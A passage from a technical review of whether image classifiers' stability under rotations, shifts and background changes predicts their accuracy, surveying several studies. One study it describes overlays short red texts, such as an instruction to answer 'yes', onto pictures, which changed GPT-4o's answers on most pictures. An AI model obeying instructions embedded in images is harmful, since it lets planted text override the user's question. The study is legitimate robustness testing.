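The strong correlations depend on using EI. With Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence instead, the Pearson correlation with accuracy was −0.86 on the validation set, but −0.17, +0.13 and −0.30 on three harder sets. A negative correlation is expected because low divergence means high invariance. The one positive value is close enough to zero to mean no relation rather than a reversed one.

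Deng and colleagues attribute this to the flat outputs that classifiers often give on hard images, which keep JS low, as they can in untrained networks. EI avoids this problem because its score rises with confidence, so it is unclear how much of its success is due to confidence and how much to invariance.

A classifier's mean EI is its consistency multiplied by its average confidence on the pictures whose predicted class did not change, where the confidence for each picture is the geometric mean of the confidences before and after the transformation. If two classifiers both keep their prediction for 80% of rotated pictures, but their average confidences on those pictures are 0.85 and 0.60, their mean EIs are 0.68 and 0.48. EI would rank them correctly if the more confident one were also more accurate, whereas consistency alone would rank them equally.

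For rotation, the paper's supplement correlates accuracy with each part of EI separately. On the validation set, every measure clearly correlated with accuracy. On the harder sets, average confidence did not correlate strongly with accuracy, and EI correlated with it somewhat more strongly than consistency alone did.

Confidence predicted accuracy better in a later study. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, tested 173 ImageNet classifiers and 89 vision-language models on the artistic renditions. Average confidence on the untransformed renditions had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with accuracy. This is a little below the figures for EI, although the two studies used different sets of models.

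*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores that need no transformed pictures. One is the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs. Over a whole test set, a high value is good. If the set is half dogs and half cats, a two-class classifier that is always right and fully confident scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and a constant classifier scores 0. Kvinge and colleagues' deviation over an orbit has the same formula, but there a low value is good because all the pictures in an orbit show the same thing.

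Another of the 12 scores is the nuclear norm, computed from the table of all output probabilities. It is highest when the predictions are confident and spread evenly over the classes. The figures below are Spearman correlations with accuracy. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue slides in which the classifier must find tumours.

| Score | Average over six ImageNet-type sets | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.81 | 0.19 |
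| Entropy difference | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The nuclear norm reaches about the same correlations as EI without rotating any images. Other properties of good classifiers also produce correlations above 0.9, so such a correlation is not distinctive evidence for invariance. The slides also show that a score can rank classifiers well on photographs but hardly at all on another kind of picture.

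A more direct way to separate invariance from confidence is a partial correlation, which measures how far two quantities go together once a third is held fixed. If r_AI is the correlation between accuracy and invariance, r_AC between accuracy and confidence, and r_IC between invariance and confidence, it is

(r_AI − r_AC r_IC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_IC²)).

If accuracy and invariance correlate at 0.93, invariance may carry a lot of information that confidence does not, or much less. If confidence correlates at 0.80 with accuracy and 0.85 with invariance, the partial correlation between accuracy and invariance, controlling for confidence, is 0.79. If those two correlations are 0.92 and 0.98, the partial correlation drops to 0.36. The invariance score in this calculation should be plain consistency, since effective invariance (EI) already contains confidence.

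### Consistency without confidence

In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) made 10 transformed copies of each test picture and recorded the share of copies that received the most common predicted class. This score does not use the model's confidence. They studied more than 3,000 models, most of which classified text, but 268 were small image classifiers from the 2020 competition Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning.

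To predict each image classifier's accuracy on a dataset it had not trained on, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores and accuracies of classifiers trained on other datasets. R² measures how well such predictions fit and is 1 when they are perfect.

| Score | R² | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency under RandAugment | 0.89 | 4.0 |
| Consistency under mirror images and crops | 0.36 | 6.0 |
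| Consistency when a patch is erased | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| Share of predictions above a confidence threshold | 0.63 | 4.4 |

RandAugment applies randomly chosen changes of geometry and colour. Consistency under these changes predicted accuracy better than confidence did, so the link between invariance and accuracy does not depend on building confidence into the score. The comparison of errors slightly favours consistency, because its fitted line uses labels from the new dataset, while the confidence threshold comes from labelled data of the old kind. But consistency under RandAugment also ranked the classifiers better, and a ranking needs no fitted line.

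In the other two rows, invariance to mirror images and crops predicted accuracy poorly, even though these are among the most common transformations in invariance tests. Ng and colleagues suggest that these transformations poorly reflect how real pictures vary. Another possible reason is that most classifiers are almost equally consistent under mild changes, so consistency barely distinguishes them. Either way, a result for one transformation does not carry over to others.

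The method also failed on some unfamiliar material. When the researchers applied it to convolutional text classifiers and sentence pairs from clinical notes, R² was at most about 0.21, compared with up to 0.58 on ordinary text. It worked much better for RoBERTa, a larger pretrained language model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls this approach promising in a discussion of ways to predict a model's behaviour on new kinds of data.

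### Response curves in a competition

The same competition provided the main test of the Gi-score, which summarises a response curve. Entrants had to predict each network's generalization gap, which is its accuracy on its training pictures minus its accuracy on new ones. All the networks were nearly perfect on their training pictures, so a large gap meant many errors on new ones. Schiff and colleagues used 550 networks in eight groups, and each group had its own combination of dataset and design.

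They evaluated predictions by conditional mutual information, where higher is better. This measures how much information a score gives about the gap beyond what the training settings, such as the network's depth, already give.

The best single version of the Gi-score averaged 21.4 over the eight groups, the same as the winning competition entry, which combined two measures. Accuracy at one fixed strength averaged 17.5, and combining it with the Gi-score reached 23.6. The best single version of the Gi-score got 42.4 for networks trained on flowers but only 0.8 for one group trained on CIFAR-10, so a tester could not know in advance how well it would work on a new kind of network.

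These results also come from an unusual transformation, which blends each training picture with another, pixel by pixel, in proportions up to half and half. In the best version, both pictures came from the same class. A blend of two dog pictures doesn't show a dog from another angle, so success with blends is not evidence about rotation or viewpoint. Gaussian noise was also tested, but it predicted the gap less well.

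The researchers tested rotation, shifts and colour changes separately, on networks trained with no, partial or full augmentation. The Gi-score beat two simpler measures in 14 of 16 comparisons. But they measured the gap on test pictures that they had transformed in the same way. The test therefore shows, for example, that tolerance of rotation on training pictures predicts tolerance of rotation on new pictures, but not that it predicts accuracy on upright ones.

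### Stable and unstable answers from one model

A comparison of classifiers can't tell you which of a classifier's predictions to trust. For that, the tester has to compare pictures. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, did this with vision-language models and 27 small changes to each picture:

- cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels sideways;
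- added borders or crops of up to 16 pixels on every side;
- shrinking to 90% of the original size, with or without a border to fill the space;
- rotations of 30 degrees either way, in a frame large enough to keep the whole picture;
- short red texts near the centre, such as an instruction to answer "yes".

The main collection, NaturalBench, has 7,600 pairs of a picture and a question. Each question appears with two pictures that require different answers. This is a useful guard against insensitivity, because a model that ignores the picture gets at least half of the pairs wrong.

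| Model | Changes that altered the answer | Pictures with at least one altered answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 23% |
| InternVL | 6% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 36% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 7% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (560 pictures) | 8% | 49% |
| GPT-4o (560 pictures) | 14% | 93% |

GPT-4o's 93% is mostly due to the red texts. At least one of them changed the model's answer for 92% of pictures, while a shift did so for only 19%. LLaVA's low figures may be partly due to its software, which shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels. In a picture 1,024 pixels wide, this reduces a 16-pixel shift to about 5 pixels.

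If each change independently flipped 7% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, 86% of pictures would have had at least one flip, since 1 − 0.93²⁷ = 0.86. The actual figure was 36%, so the flips were concentrated in a minority of pictures, which averaged about five flips each.

The type of question also matters. On SeedBench, another collection, shifting the picture changed the same model's answer at least once for 31% of counting questions, but only 16% of questions about what an object is, which are closer to classification. Some changes after a rotation may be correct, because NaturalBench includes questions about direction. But with those questions separated out, rotating the pictures to angles around the full circle still changed answers to the other questions for a considerable number of pictures.

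The study then compared stability with accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench. Besides changing the pictures, it used another model to rephrase each question and translate it into 11 languages.

| Questions included | Share of all questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 79% |
| Stable when rephrased | 67% | 85% |
| Stable when translated | 61% | 87% |
| Stable when the picture changed | 71% | 88% |
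| Stable under picture changes and rephrasing | 55% | 89% |
| Stable under all three | 43% | 91% |

The 71% figure for stable pictures does not quite match the flip results, which imply 64%. With either figure, accuracy on the unstable pictures is about 56 to 62%, far below the 88% on stable ones. Finding that an answer is stable roughly doubles the odds that it is right, from 3.7 to 1 to 7.3 to 1, a likelihood ratio of about 2.

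This is useful but modest evidence. The model was wrong on 12% of the stable pictures, and a tester who looked only for flips would have missed all of these errors, which made up more than a third of the model's total.

### Comparing pictures with equal confidence

Visual stability had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's confidence, so the stable answers were mostly the confident ones. Confident answers tend to be right more often anyway, and measuring confidence takes only one run, whereas measuring stability takes 27 more.

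Stability might add little to confidence as a predictor of accuracy. The invented figures below illustrate this with 1,000 answers grouped by confidence. Within each group, stable and unstable answers are equally accurate.

| Answers | Stable | Correct among stable | Unstable | Correct among unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 with high confidence | 655 | 598 (91%) | 45 | 41 (91%) |
| 300 with low confidence | 55 | 27 (49%) | 245 | 121 (49%) |
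| All 1,000 | 710 | 625 (88%) | 290 | 162 (56%) |

In this example, overall accuracy is 79%, accuracy on stable answers is 88%, and the correlation between stability and high confidence is 0.76. All three figures agree with the published results, yet stability tells us nothing about whether an answer is correct once we know the confidence. The published figures neither establish nor rule out that this is what happened. A tester can check by sorting pictures into narrow bands of confidence and comparing the accuracy of stable and unstable answers within each band.

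In a related calculation, Rosenfeld and colleagues measured the mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another) between stability under picture changes and stability under changes of wording. When they held confidence fixed, 28% of the mutual information remained. Stability therefore seems to reflect something besides confidence, but the calculation does not show that whatever else it reflects helps to predict which answers are right.

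Older work on ordinary classifiers gives some reason to think that invariance can predict correct classification. In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) trained a second classifier to detect the errors of a first one from its outputs on several transformed copies of a picture. They give an example of two pictures on which the first classifier was equally confident, but only one of which it classified correctly. Across the transformed copies, its probabilities stayed fairly steady for the correctly classified picture and fluctuated for the other, though a single pair doesn't show how often this happens.

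*Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) also reports that predictions are generally stable for correctly classified pictures and tend not to be for misclassified ones. Whether a wrong prediction changes depends partly on the size of the transformation. One-pixel shifts, for example, left most of DINOv2's wrong labels unchanged, so they would expose few of its errors.

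Stability is most useful when confidence scores are missing or unreliable, as with a service that returns only text. Measuring it still requires extra runs of the classifier.

### Small models that predict a larger one's errors

Rosenfeld and colleagues also asked whether the stability of small open models' answers could predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash, a larger closed model, would be right. For each question, they recorded whether the small models' answers stayed the same under each type of change. They trained a linear classifier on three quarters of the questions, using whether Gemini had answered correctly as the label, and tested it on the rest.

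Gemini was right on 82% of all questions. The linear classifier picked out a set of questions on which Gemini was right 92% of the time, and this set contained 40% of all Gemini's correct answers. A set picked using Gemini's own confidence, with the same 92% accuracy, contained only 21% of them.

Gemini's flip test used 560 pictures. If this analysis used the same pictures, the quarter used for testing has 140 and the 92% comes from about 50 answers, which would give a 95% interval of about 81% to 97%. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o are no longer their makers' newest models, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

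A small model's stability can predict Gemini's success only because some questions are easier than others for most models, so it isn't evidence of what Gemini has learned. The small models did tend to be stable on the same pictures, though only weakly, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.35. When a classifier keeps the label "dog" through every rotation, part of the reason may be that the photograph is clear and typical. Such a photograph is also more likely to be labeled correctly, so stability can predict a correct label without showing that the classifier has learned the concept of a dog.

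### From many models to one class

A strong correlation across models makes it reasonable to prefer the more invariant of two similar classifiers when no labels are available, but the correlation gives only a rough estimate of how accurate either one is. Suppose the classifiers in a comparison are typically about 75% accurate, and their rescaled accuracies, ln(a/(1 − a)) for accuracy a, have a standard deviation of 0.5. With a correlation of 0.93, a classifier whose EI predicts 75% accuracy could be anywhere from about 68% to 81% accurate.

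Converting EI into a percentage also requires labelled results from comparable models, which may be hard to find. Tu and colleagues plotted accuracy on ordinary pictures against accuracy on unusual ones, and vision-language models followed different lines from ImageNet classifiers. The relation between EI and accuracy could also differ between kinds of model. Deng and colleagues expect networks with built-in rotation invariance to depart from their trend. A classifier trained specifically to lower its flip rate might also depart from it, because the flip rate could fall without any gain in accuracy.

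Deng and colleagues also kept the classifier the same and changed the test set, which is more relevant to judging a single model. They damaged ImageNet pictures in different ways, such as blur and noise, and to different degrees. For each of three classifiers, the correlation between EI and accuracy across the resulting sets was above 0.93. If a classifier's EI drops sharply on a new batch of pictures, its accuracy has probably dropped too. Confidence could again explain the correlation instead, since damaged pictures usually lower it as well.

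None of these correlations applies to a single class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a classifier that got every Tibetan terrier wrong would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on a balanced test set. If it called them all Lhasa apsos with the same confidence before and after a rotation, its EI need not change. Accuracy also measures learning only in the behavioural sense. A shortcut feature present in all the test pictures can raise both accuracy and stability. Test sets of sketches and renditions reduce this risk because they remove many of the colours, textures and backgrounds a shortcut might depend on.

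To judge one class, the tester has to label some pictures, including ones with stable predictions. If 3 out of 100 randomly chosen stable "dog" predictions are wrong, the error rate among all such predictions is probably between 1% and 9%. The tester also needs a second sample, of pictures that do show dogs, to find the ones that the classifier consistently calls something else.

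## Finding out where the invariance comes from

Checking the stable predictions against correct labels can confirm that a classifier is right about dogs at every angle tested, but it can't explain why the predictions are stable. The stability may come from the network's design, the software that prepares the picture, the variety of the training pictures, or the colour of the lawn behind the dog, and each of these needs a different test.

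### The power-spectrum classifier

Azulay and Weiss's example of full invariance to shifts is a classifier that uses only the picture's power spectrum. The Fourier transform describes a row of N pixels x₀, x₁, … as a sum of waves. For wave number k it computes

Fₖ = Σₙ xₙ e^(−2πikn/N),

where i is the imaginary unit. Fₖ is a complex number whose length gives the strength of the wave and whose angle gives its position. The power spectrum keeps only the squared lengths |Fₖ|². A cyclic shift by s pixels multiplies Fₖ by e^(−2πiks/N), a number of length 1, which changes the angle but not the length.

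The row 3 1 0 0, for example, has the power spectrum 16, 10, 4, 10, and so does the shifted row 0 3 1 0. The rest of the classifier receives the same list after every cyclic shift, so the classifier is invariant to these shifts before training, after training, and even after training on random labels.

The reversed row 0 0 1 3 also has the same power spectrum. In two dimensions, any picture has the same power spectrum after a half turn, so the classifier can't distinguish a 6 from the 9 you get by turning it upside down, however long it trains.

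Two tests reveal this kind of invariance. One is to repeat the shift test on a copy that is untrained or was trained on shuffled labels. If the flip rate is still zero, the invariance did not come from the real labels. The other is to shift a crop inside a larger picture, which brings in new pixels and so changes the power spectrum.

Azulay and Weiss warn that designing a classifier to guarantee invariance for every pattern may lower its performance on image collections where photographers strongly tend to place and size objects in similar ways, because position and size then help identify the object.

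### Choosing a crop by a random score

Software placed in front of a network can make its output more stable without changing the network. Shifman and Weiss's crop-selection method works as follows:

1. Take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and list every crop of 140 by 140 pixels. There are 85 × 85 = 7,225 of them.
2. Multiply each pixel of a crop by a random number, add up the products, and keep the remainder after dividing by a constant. This is the crop's score. The random numbers are drawn once and stay the same for all crops and pictures.
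3. Discard crops at the edge and crops that don't score higher than all eight of their neighbours. Choose the highest-scoring crop that is left.
4. Run the network on that crop, and use the result as the output for the whole picture.

A small example shows why this helps. The row of pixels is 2 5 9 4 1 3, each crop is two adjacent pixels, and the score of a crop (a, b) is the last digit of 3a + 7b. The five scores are 1, 8, 5, 9 and 4, so the method chooses 4 1, the crop with the highest score. If the content moves one pixel to the left and a 6 enters on the right, the row becomes 5 9 4 1 3 6 and the scores are 8, 5, 9, 4 and 1. The method chooses 4 1 again, so the network receives the same input as before.

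The method fails only if a shift removes the highest-scoring crop at the edge of the picture or brings in a higher-scoring one. A picture and its eight one-pixel shifts together contain 87 × 87 crop positions, of which 83 × 83 occur in all nine versions. If the highest score is equally likely to be at any position, the probability that the same crop scores highest in all nine versions is at least (83/87)², or 91%.

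With DINOv2, the share of photographs that kept the same nearest neighbour under every one-pixel shift rose from 62.4% to 94.7%. This is above 91% because two different crops often have the same neighbour. Shifman and Weiss also tried a score that favours bright or dark blobs, and so has some connection to objects. The share with that score was 95.1%, hardly better than with a random one. The share that kept the same label rose less, from 93.5% to 98.7%.

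None of this required retraining. DINOv2 has the same weights with and without the crop selection, so the gain in stability can't be evidence that it learned anything more about terriers. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 84.1% to 82.7%, because the network receives only part of each picture. ConvNeXt-L's accuracy fell more, from 83.5% to 78.1%, with the random score.

A version for cyclic shifts also includes crops that wrap around the edges. Every cyclic shift of a picture has the same set of crops, so the method always selects the same one and the output is exactly invariant, whatever network follows.

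A tester with access to the network can run it without the crop selection. A tester who can reach it only through a service can try changes that the method doesn't cover. The method handles only whole-pixel shifts, and its effect weakens as shifts grow. Only 61% of photographs kept the same neighbour across all shifts of up to nine pixels. If a classifier is perfectly stable under one-pixel shifts but much less stable under half-pixel shifts or slight changes of size, the stability probably comes from a mechanism for whole-pixel shifts.

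### Training for stability

Moskalev and colleagues' networks, which classified handwritten digits in four orientations, were invariant for three different reasons. One kind had invariance built in. Another learned it from augmentation. For the third kind, the researchers used augmentation and also added a penalty to the training loss,

ν · ½‖f(x) − f(gx)‖²,

summed over pictures and transformations, where f gives the logits and ν sets the strength of the penalty. They repeated the experiment with cyclic shifts in three steps.

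| Transformations | Source of invariance | Accuracy | Similarity of saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns | Built in | 94.6% | 1.00 |
| Quarter turns | Augmentation | 94.0% | 0.17 |
| Quarter turns | Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.95 |
| Cyclic shifts | Built in | 96.6% | 1.00 |
| Cyclic shifts | Augmentation | 96.2% | 0.57 |
| Cyclic shifts | Augmentation and penalty | 93.1% | 0.95 |

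The researchers increased the penalty until the similarity reached 0.95, so the 0.95 itself is not a finding. They found that reaching it lowered accuracy by about six percentage points for quarter turns and three for shifts.

Moskalev and colleagues conclude from the 0.17 that the augmented networks learned a separate set of features for each orientation. A plot of the last hidden layer's features supports this, because different orientations of the same digit were often far apart, though still inside the region for their class.

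Two details of the experiment probably lower the 0.17. The saliency maps kept only pixels that scored at least 90% of the maximum, so two maps can differ because a different pixel scored slightly higher. The networks were also plain perceptrons, in which every pixel has its own weights, so what a network learns about a stroke on the left doesn't automatically carry over to the same stroke at the top.

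### Why the penalty makes a network less sensitive to everything

As a side effect, the penalty reduces how strongly the logit can respond to a change of a given size, which is easiest to see in a linear classifier with a single logit. Suppose the picture has two pixels, a and b, the logit is 3a + b, and the transformation swaps the pixels. The picture (1, 0) differs from its swapped version by (1, −1), and their logits differ by 2. Reducing the penalty step by step removes the part of the weights that responds to (1, −1), moving the weights from (3, 1) to (2, 2). The logit then no longer changes when the pixels swap, but its largest possible response to a change of length 1 has also fallen, from √10 ≈ 3.16 to √8 ≈ 2.83.

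Moskalev and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear networks. Reducing the penalty on its own can never increase the largest response. The proof does not show that every response falls, and in the example the logit responds to an equal brightening of both pixels exactly as before.

With real pictures, though, a penalty aimed at rotation also suppresses most responses to noise. The digits were 36 by 36 pixels, so a picture is a point in a space of 1,296 dimensions. Patterns that look the same after a quarter turn take up only 324 of these dimensions. If the training digits are varied enough, the penalty pushes a linear network to ignore the other 972, which on average hold three quarters of the squared length of random noise.

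The researchers measured the largest response of the actual networks' logits to any very small change in the picture. It was considerably smaller with a penalty than with augmentation alone. They got the same result with a penalty on the KL divergence, and with one that divides the change in the logits by the logits' size. The last version matters because a network can't lower it just by shrinking all its logits. They attribute the loss of accuracy to this reduced response, which they compare to the effect of strong weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small.

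So a classifier trained with such a penalty may pass a rotation test partly because it is less sensitive to all changes in its input. The matched-noise control can detect this, because the classifier's response to noise will have dropped too.

### Unfamiliar pictures

Moskalev and colleagues then tested how well each kind of invariance holds up when the pictures change. They blended the digits with increasing proportions of clothing pictures from the Fashion-MNIST dataset and measured the KL divergence between outputs for different orientations.

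The divergence rose rapidly in the augmented networks even when only a little clothing was mixed in, but it stayed low in the networks with built-in invariance and in those trained with the penalty. The networks with built-in invariance also kept a larger share of their accuracy than the augmented ones. The networks trained with the penalty kept a larger share than the augmented ones for shifts, but not for rotations.

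The low divergence of the penalised networks may not show that they learned anything about rotation, because a network that responds weakly to any change will give similar outputs for different orientations of a shirt. The result for the augmented networks is easier to interpret. Their invariance depended on the input looking like a digit from the training set, as Azulay and Weiss found for shifts of ImageNet photographs.

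If the flip rate rises sharply on unfamiliar pictures, or under transformations absent from training, that suggests the classifier learned its invariance from examples rather than getting it from its design.

### Classes with few examples

Learned invariance can also differ between classes in the same classifier. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues studied this in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022), using Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They removed training pictures so that class sizes fell steeply, from 4,828 pictures in the largest class to about 1,200 in the second, 48 in the tenth and 5 in the smallest classes.

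They made three versions of this training set. In the first, they rotated each picture by a random angle. In the second, they varied the background brightness, and in the third, the stroke thickness. Each picture appeared at one setting, so a class with five pictures appeared at only five angles. All three changes affect every character in the same way, so in principle a network could learn about them from the large classes and apply what it learned to the small ones.

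Invariance mostly didn't carry over from the common classes to the rare ones. The researchers measured the KL divergence between a classifier's outputs for original and transformed test pictures, separately for each class, and averaged the results over 30 classifiers that differed in which characters were common or rare. For all three transformations, invariance fell as classes got smaller. Showing pictures from the small classes more often in the later part of training helped, but a large gap remained.

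Small classes had fewer characters and fewer angles, so either could explain the trend. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues gave every class the same number of original characters, so that large classes differed only in having more transformed versions of them. The trend was the same, so most of it comes from how many versions the network has seen.

They then trained a second network to imitate the changes without being told the class, and used it to create more versions of the pictures in small classes. This made invariance more even across classes and raised average accuracy on most of their datasets. It brought no improvement on iNaturalist, a much larger collection with 8,142 species.

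An overall flip rate can hide such differences. If 900 of 1,000 test pictures come from common classes with a flip rate of 2%, and 100 come from rare classes with a flip rate of 30%, the overall rate is 4.8%. Testing whether the classifier has learned a rare breed of dog requires the flip rate for pictures whose true label is that breed. The sample must also be large enough to estimate that rate precisely. With 3 flips in 20 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate runs from about 3% to 38%.

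### Classes never transformed in training

Another way to find the source of invariance is to leave one class untransformed during training. An experimenter can train one copy of the classifier with rotated pictures of every class and another with rotated pictures of every class except dogs, then compare their flip rates on rotated dogs. If the rates are 5% and 6%, the classifier has acquired a general tolerance of rotation that extends to dogs, and its stability on dogs is weak evidence about dogs in particular. If they are 5% and 40%, the classifier needed rotated dogs in its training data. Its invariance then depends on something in the dog pictures, though that could still be a shortcut feature.

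General tolerance is possible, as Biscione and Bowers's matching experiments with new objects also suggest. In *Domain Generalization in Robust Invariant Representation*, Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the picture from it. Their autoencoder estimates the angle of rotation separately, so the list doesn't have to include it. They trained it on rotated digits from 0 to 4, then tested whether its lists could be used to match rotated digits from 5 to 9.

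The autoencoder did well, even when trained on fewer digits, and it did better than a version without the separate angle. It also did well on clothing after training only on digits, and on the faces of people who weren't in its training data. But each matching pair was a picture and its own rotated copy, so the network never had to recognise the same digit in two people's handwriting, and it could match rotated shirts without having learned what a shirt is.

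Zhou and colleagues' classifiers had no separate part for representing the angle and were trained only to give the right label. This difference in design may explain why their invariance largely failed to carry over even to rare classes, while the other study's networks carried theirs over to new classes. The two studies also used different measures and training data, so comparing them doesn't settle whether the design is responsible.

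### Do separate features count against a classifier?

If a network uses different features for an upright 4 and a 4 on its side, it is debatable whether it has learned one class or several that share a label.

Moskalev and colleagues argue that such a network lacks genuine invariance, and the practical evidence supports them. Its stability broke down quickly once the pictures changed. It also has to learn from examples at each orientation, which is a problem for classes with few examples. People who have learned what a 4 is don't need to see every new style of 4 in four orientations.

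However, the augmented networks were right almost as often as those with built-in invariance, so within the tested range they satisfied the behavioural sense about as well. The basis sense requires predictions to rest on what makes something a 4, and a network could meet that requirement by detecting the right strokes separately in each orientation. Networks with built-in invariance also apply their filters in four orientations, but the four versions of each filter are exact rotated copies, so whatever the network learns from an upright digit also applies to the other three orientations.

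This suggests that it is better to ask whether training the features for one orientation also improves those for others. A tester can add a new breed of dog to the training set only in upright photographs, then test the classifier on rotated ones. If it recognises the breed on its side, the features share enough for practical purposes, however different the saliency maps look. If it doesn't, its knowledge of dogs is divided by orientation, and its accuracy at one angle is weak evidence of its accuracy at another.

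Separate features are therefore a reason to limit the claim to the angles and kinds of picture tested, but they don't show that the classifier relies on the wrong features. Saliency maps can match perfectly even when it does. For example, if a classifier relies on the water around a duck in all four orientations, the similarity is 1.00.

### Texture, colour and local shape

The average colour of a picture, like the pixel count in the stars and moons problem, stays the same after any cyclic shift or quarter turn. A classifier that labels every mostly green picture "sheep" therefore passes both tests, and one that relies on the texture of fur will also pass many rotation tests.

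Concern about texture goes back to two papers from 2019. Brendel and Bethge's BagNets did surprisingly well on ImageNet by adding up evidence from small patches of a picture, regardless of how the patches were arranged. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a boat with the surface of a chair. Convolutional networks mostly classified these pictures by texture, while people classified them by shape.

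*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the second experiment. The "texture" included colours and bits of outline. It also covered the background as well as the object, so the networks received more evidence for the texture's class. Finally, people answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have pushed them towards choosing by shape.

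They propose removing one feature at a time instead of making features compete. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid disrupts the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also disrupts the local shapes. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each classifier kept on 800 pictures from 16 broad categories. Twenty people did the same task, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second.

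| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. The gap between the second and third columns overstates the reliance on shape, because the changes differ in strength. They measured that the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while a smoothing filter almost the same as the one used in the test left about 52% of the texture. The smoothed pictures may therefore have kept some of the texture that the ResNet-50 relies on. The comparison between classifiers is safer, since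 all of them were tested on the same pictures, and it shows that current models depend less on any single one of these features than the older ResNet-50 does.

Results for photographs of objects don't carry over to other kinds of picture. When the researchers trained ResNet-50s on medical pictures, most depended heavily on colour, and those trained on aerial pictures depended more on texture. Such dependence can be reasonable, since texture is part of what makes a ploughed field one, and colour can be a sign of disease. But *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) notes that a classifier may also link a disease to the scanner that took the picture. Rotating a picture doesn't remove the scanner's characteristic contrast, so a rotation test would miss this shortcut.

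### Backgrounds in current models

Backgrounds are still a problem for vision-language models. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put every object in 20 different settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then shifted, mirrored, rotated and otherwise changed the results. For one version of CLIP, called ViT-B/16, accuracy was as follows:

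| Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | about 76% |
| New background | 52.2% |
| New background, shifted | 51.7% |
| New background, mirrored left to right | 52.3% |
| New background, rotated | 42.6% |
| New background, object resized | 25.0% |
| New background, new viewpoint | 26.1% |

Changing the background cost 24 percentage points, and shifting the result cost only half a point more. Among all 18 models in the study, shifting never cost more than 2 points. These are accuracies, so flips in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Even so, a model can lose almost nothing under shifts while being wrong about nearly half the pictures. (The paper's text says that rotation has little or no effect, but its figures show a loss of about 10 points for this model.)

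The average conceals large differences between classes. Some lost almost nothing with a new background, while others lost more than 50 points.

The researchers also checked which part of the picture each wrong prediction came from. Their method groups patches with similar features, blocks the network's attention to one group at a time, and records how much worse the picture then matches the predicted class name. It then compares the important patches with an outline of the object. For ViT-B/16, only 15.6% of the errors on pictures with new backgrounds came mainly from the background. These errors occurred on about 7% of all the pictures, much less than the 24-point loss.

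There are at least two ways to reconcile these figures. A familiar background may help the model choose between similar classes, such as two species of ape. Without that background, the model still relies on the animal but picks the wrong species, and the method doesn't count this as a background error. The editing model may also have altered some of the objects, in which case part of the 24-point loss wasn't caused by the change of background. The loss is best read as an upper limit on how much CLIP relied on the original backgrounds.

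The same method found correct predictions that relied on the background. CLIP correctly labelled a photograph of a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, but mainly because of the water. Its prediction would probably stay the same after a small shift or tilt, since the water moves with the bird.

Work on newer models reports similar problems. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading associations to test large vision-language models on. Training on artificial examples helped the models with associations they hadn't seen, but lowered their overall performance. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), such models may keep relying on the background even when the object is missing or contradicts it.

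*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* describes extra training with artificial pictures that makes a model's features depend less on the background. The paper tests the method on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land birds and water birds against both kinds of background. In training, every bird appeared in its usual setting, so a classifier could have sorted them by background alone. The resulting classifier was still right more than 90% of the time on the hardest combination of bird and background.

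### Separating the object from its background

To find out whether the invariance comes from the background, a tester can cut the dog out of the photograph, fill the hole, and paste the dog somewhere else. Cutting and filling leave marks, so the tester should compare the result with a version in which the dog was cut out and pasted back in its original place. If the prediction already changes for that version, the editing caused the change, and the tester should leave the photograph out.

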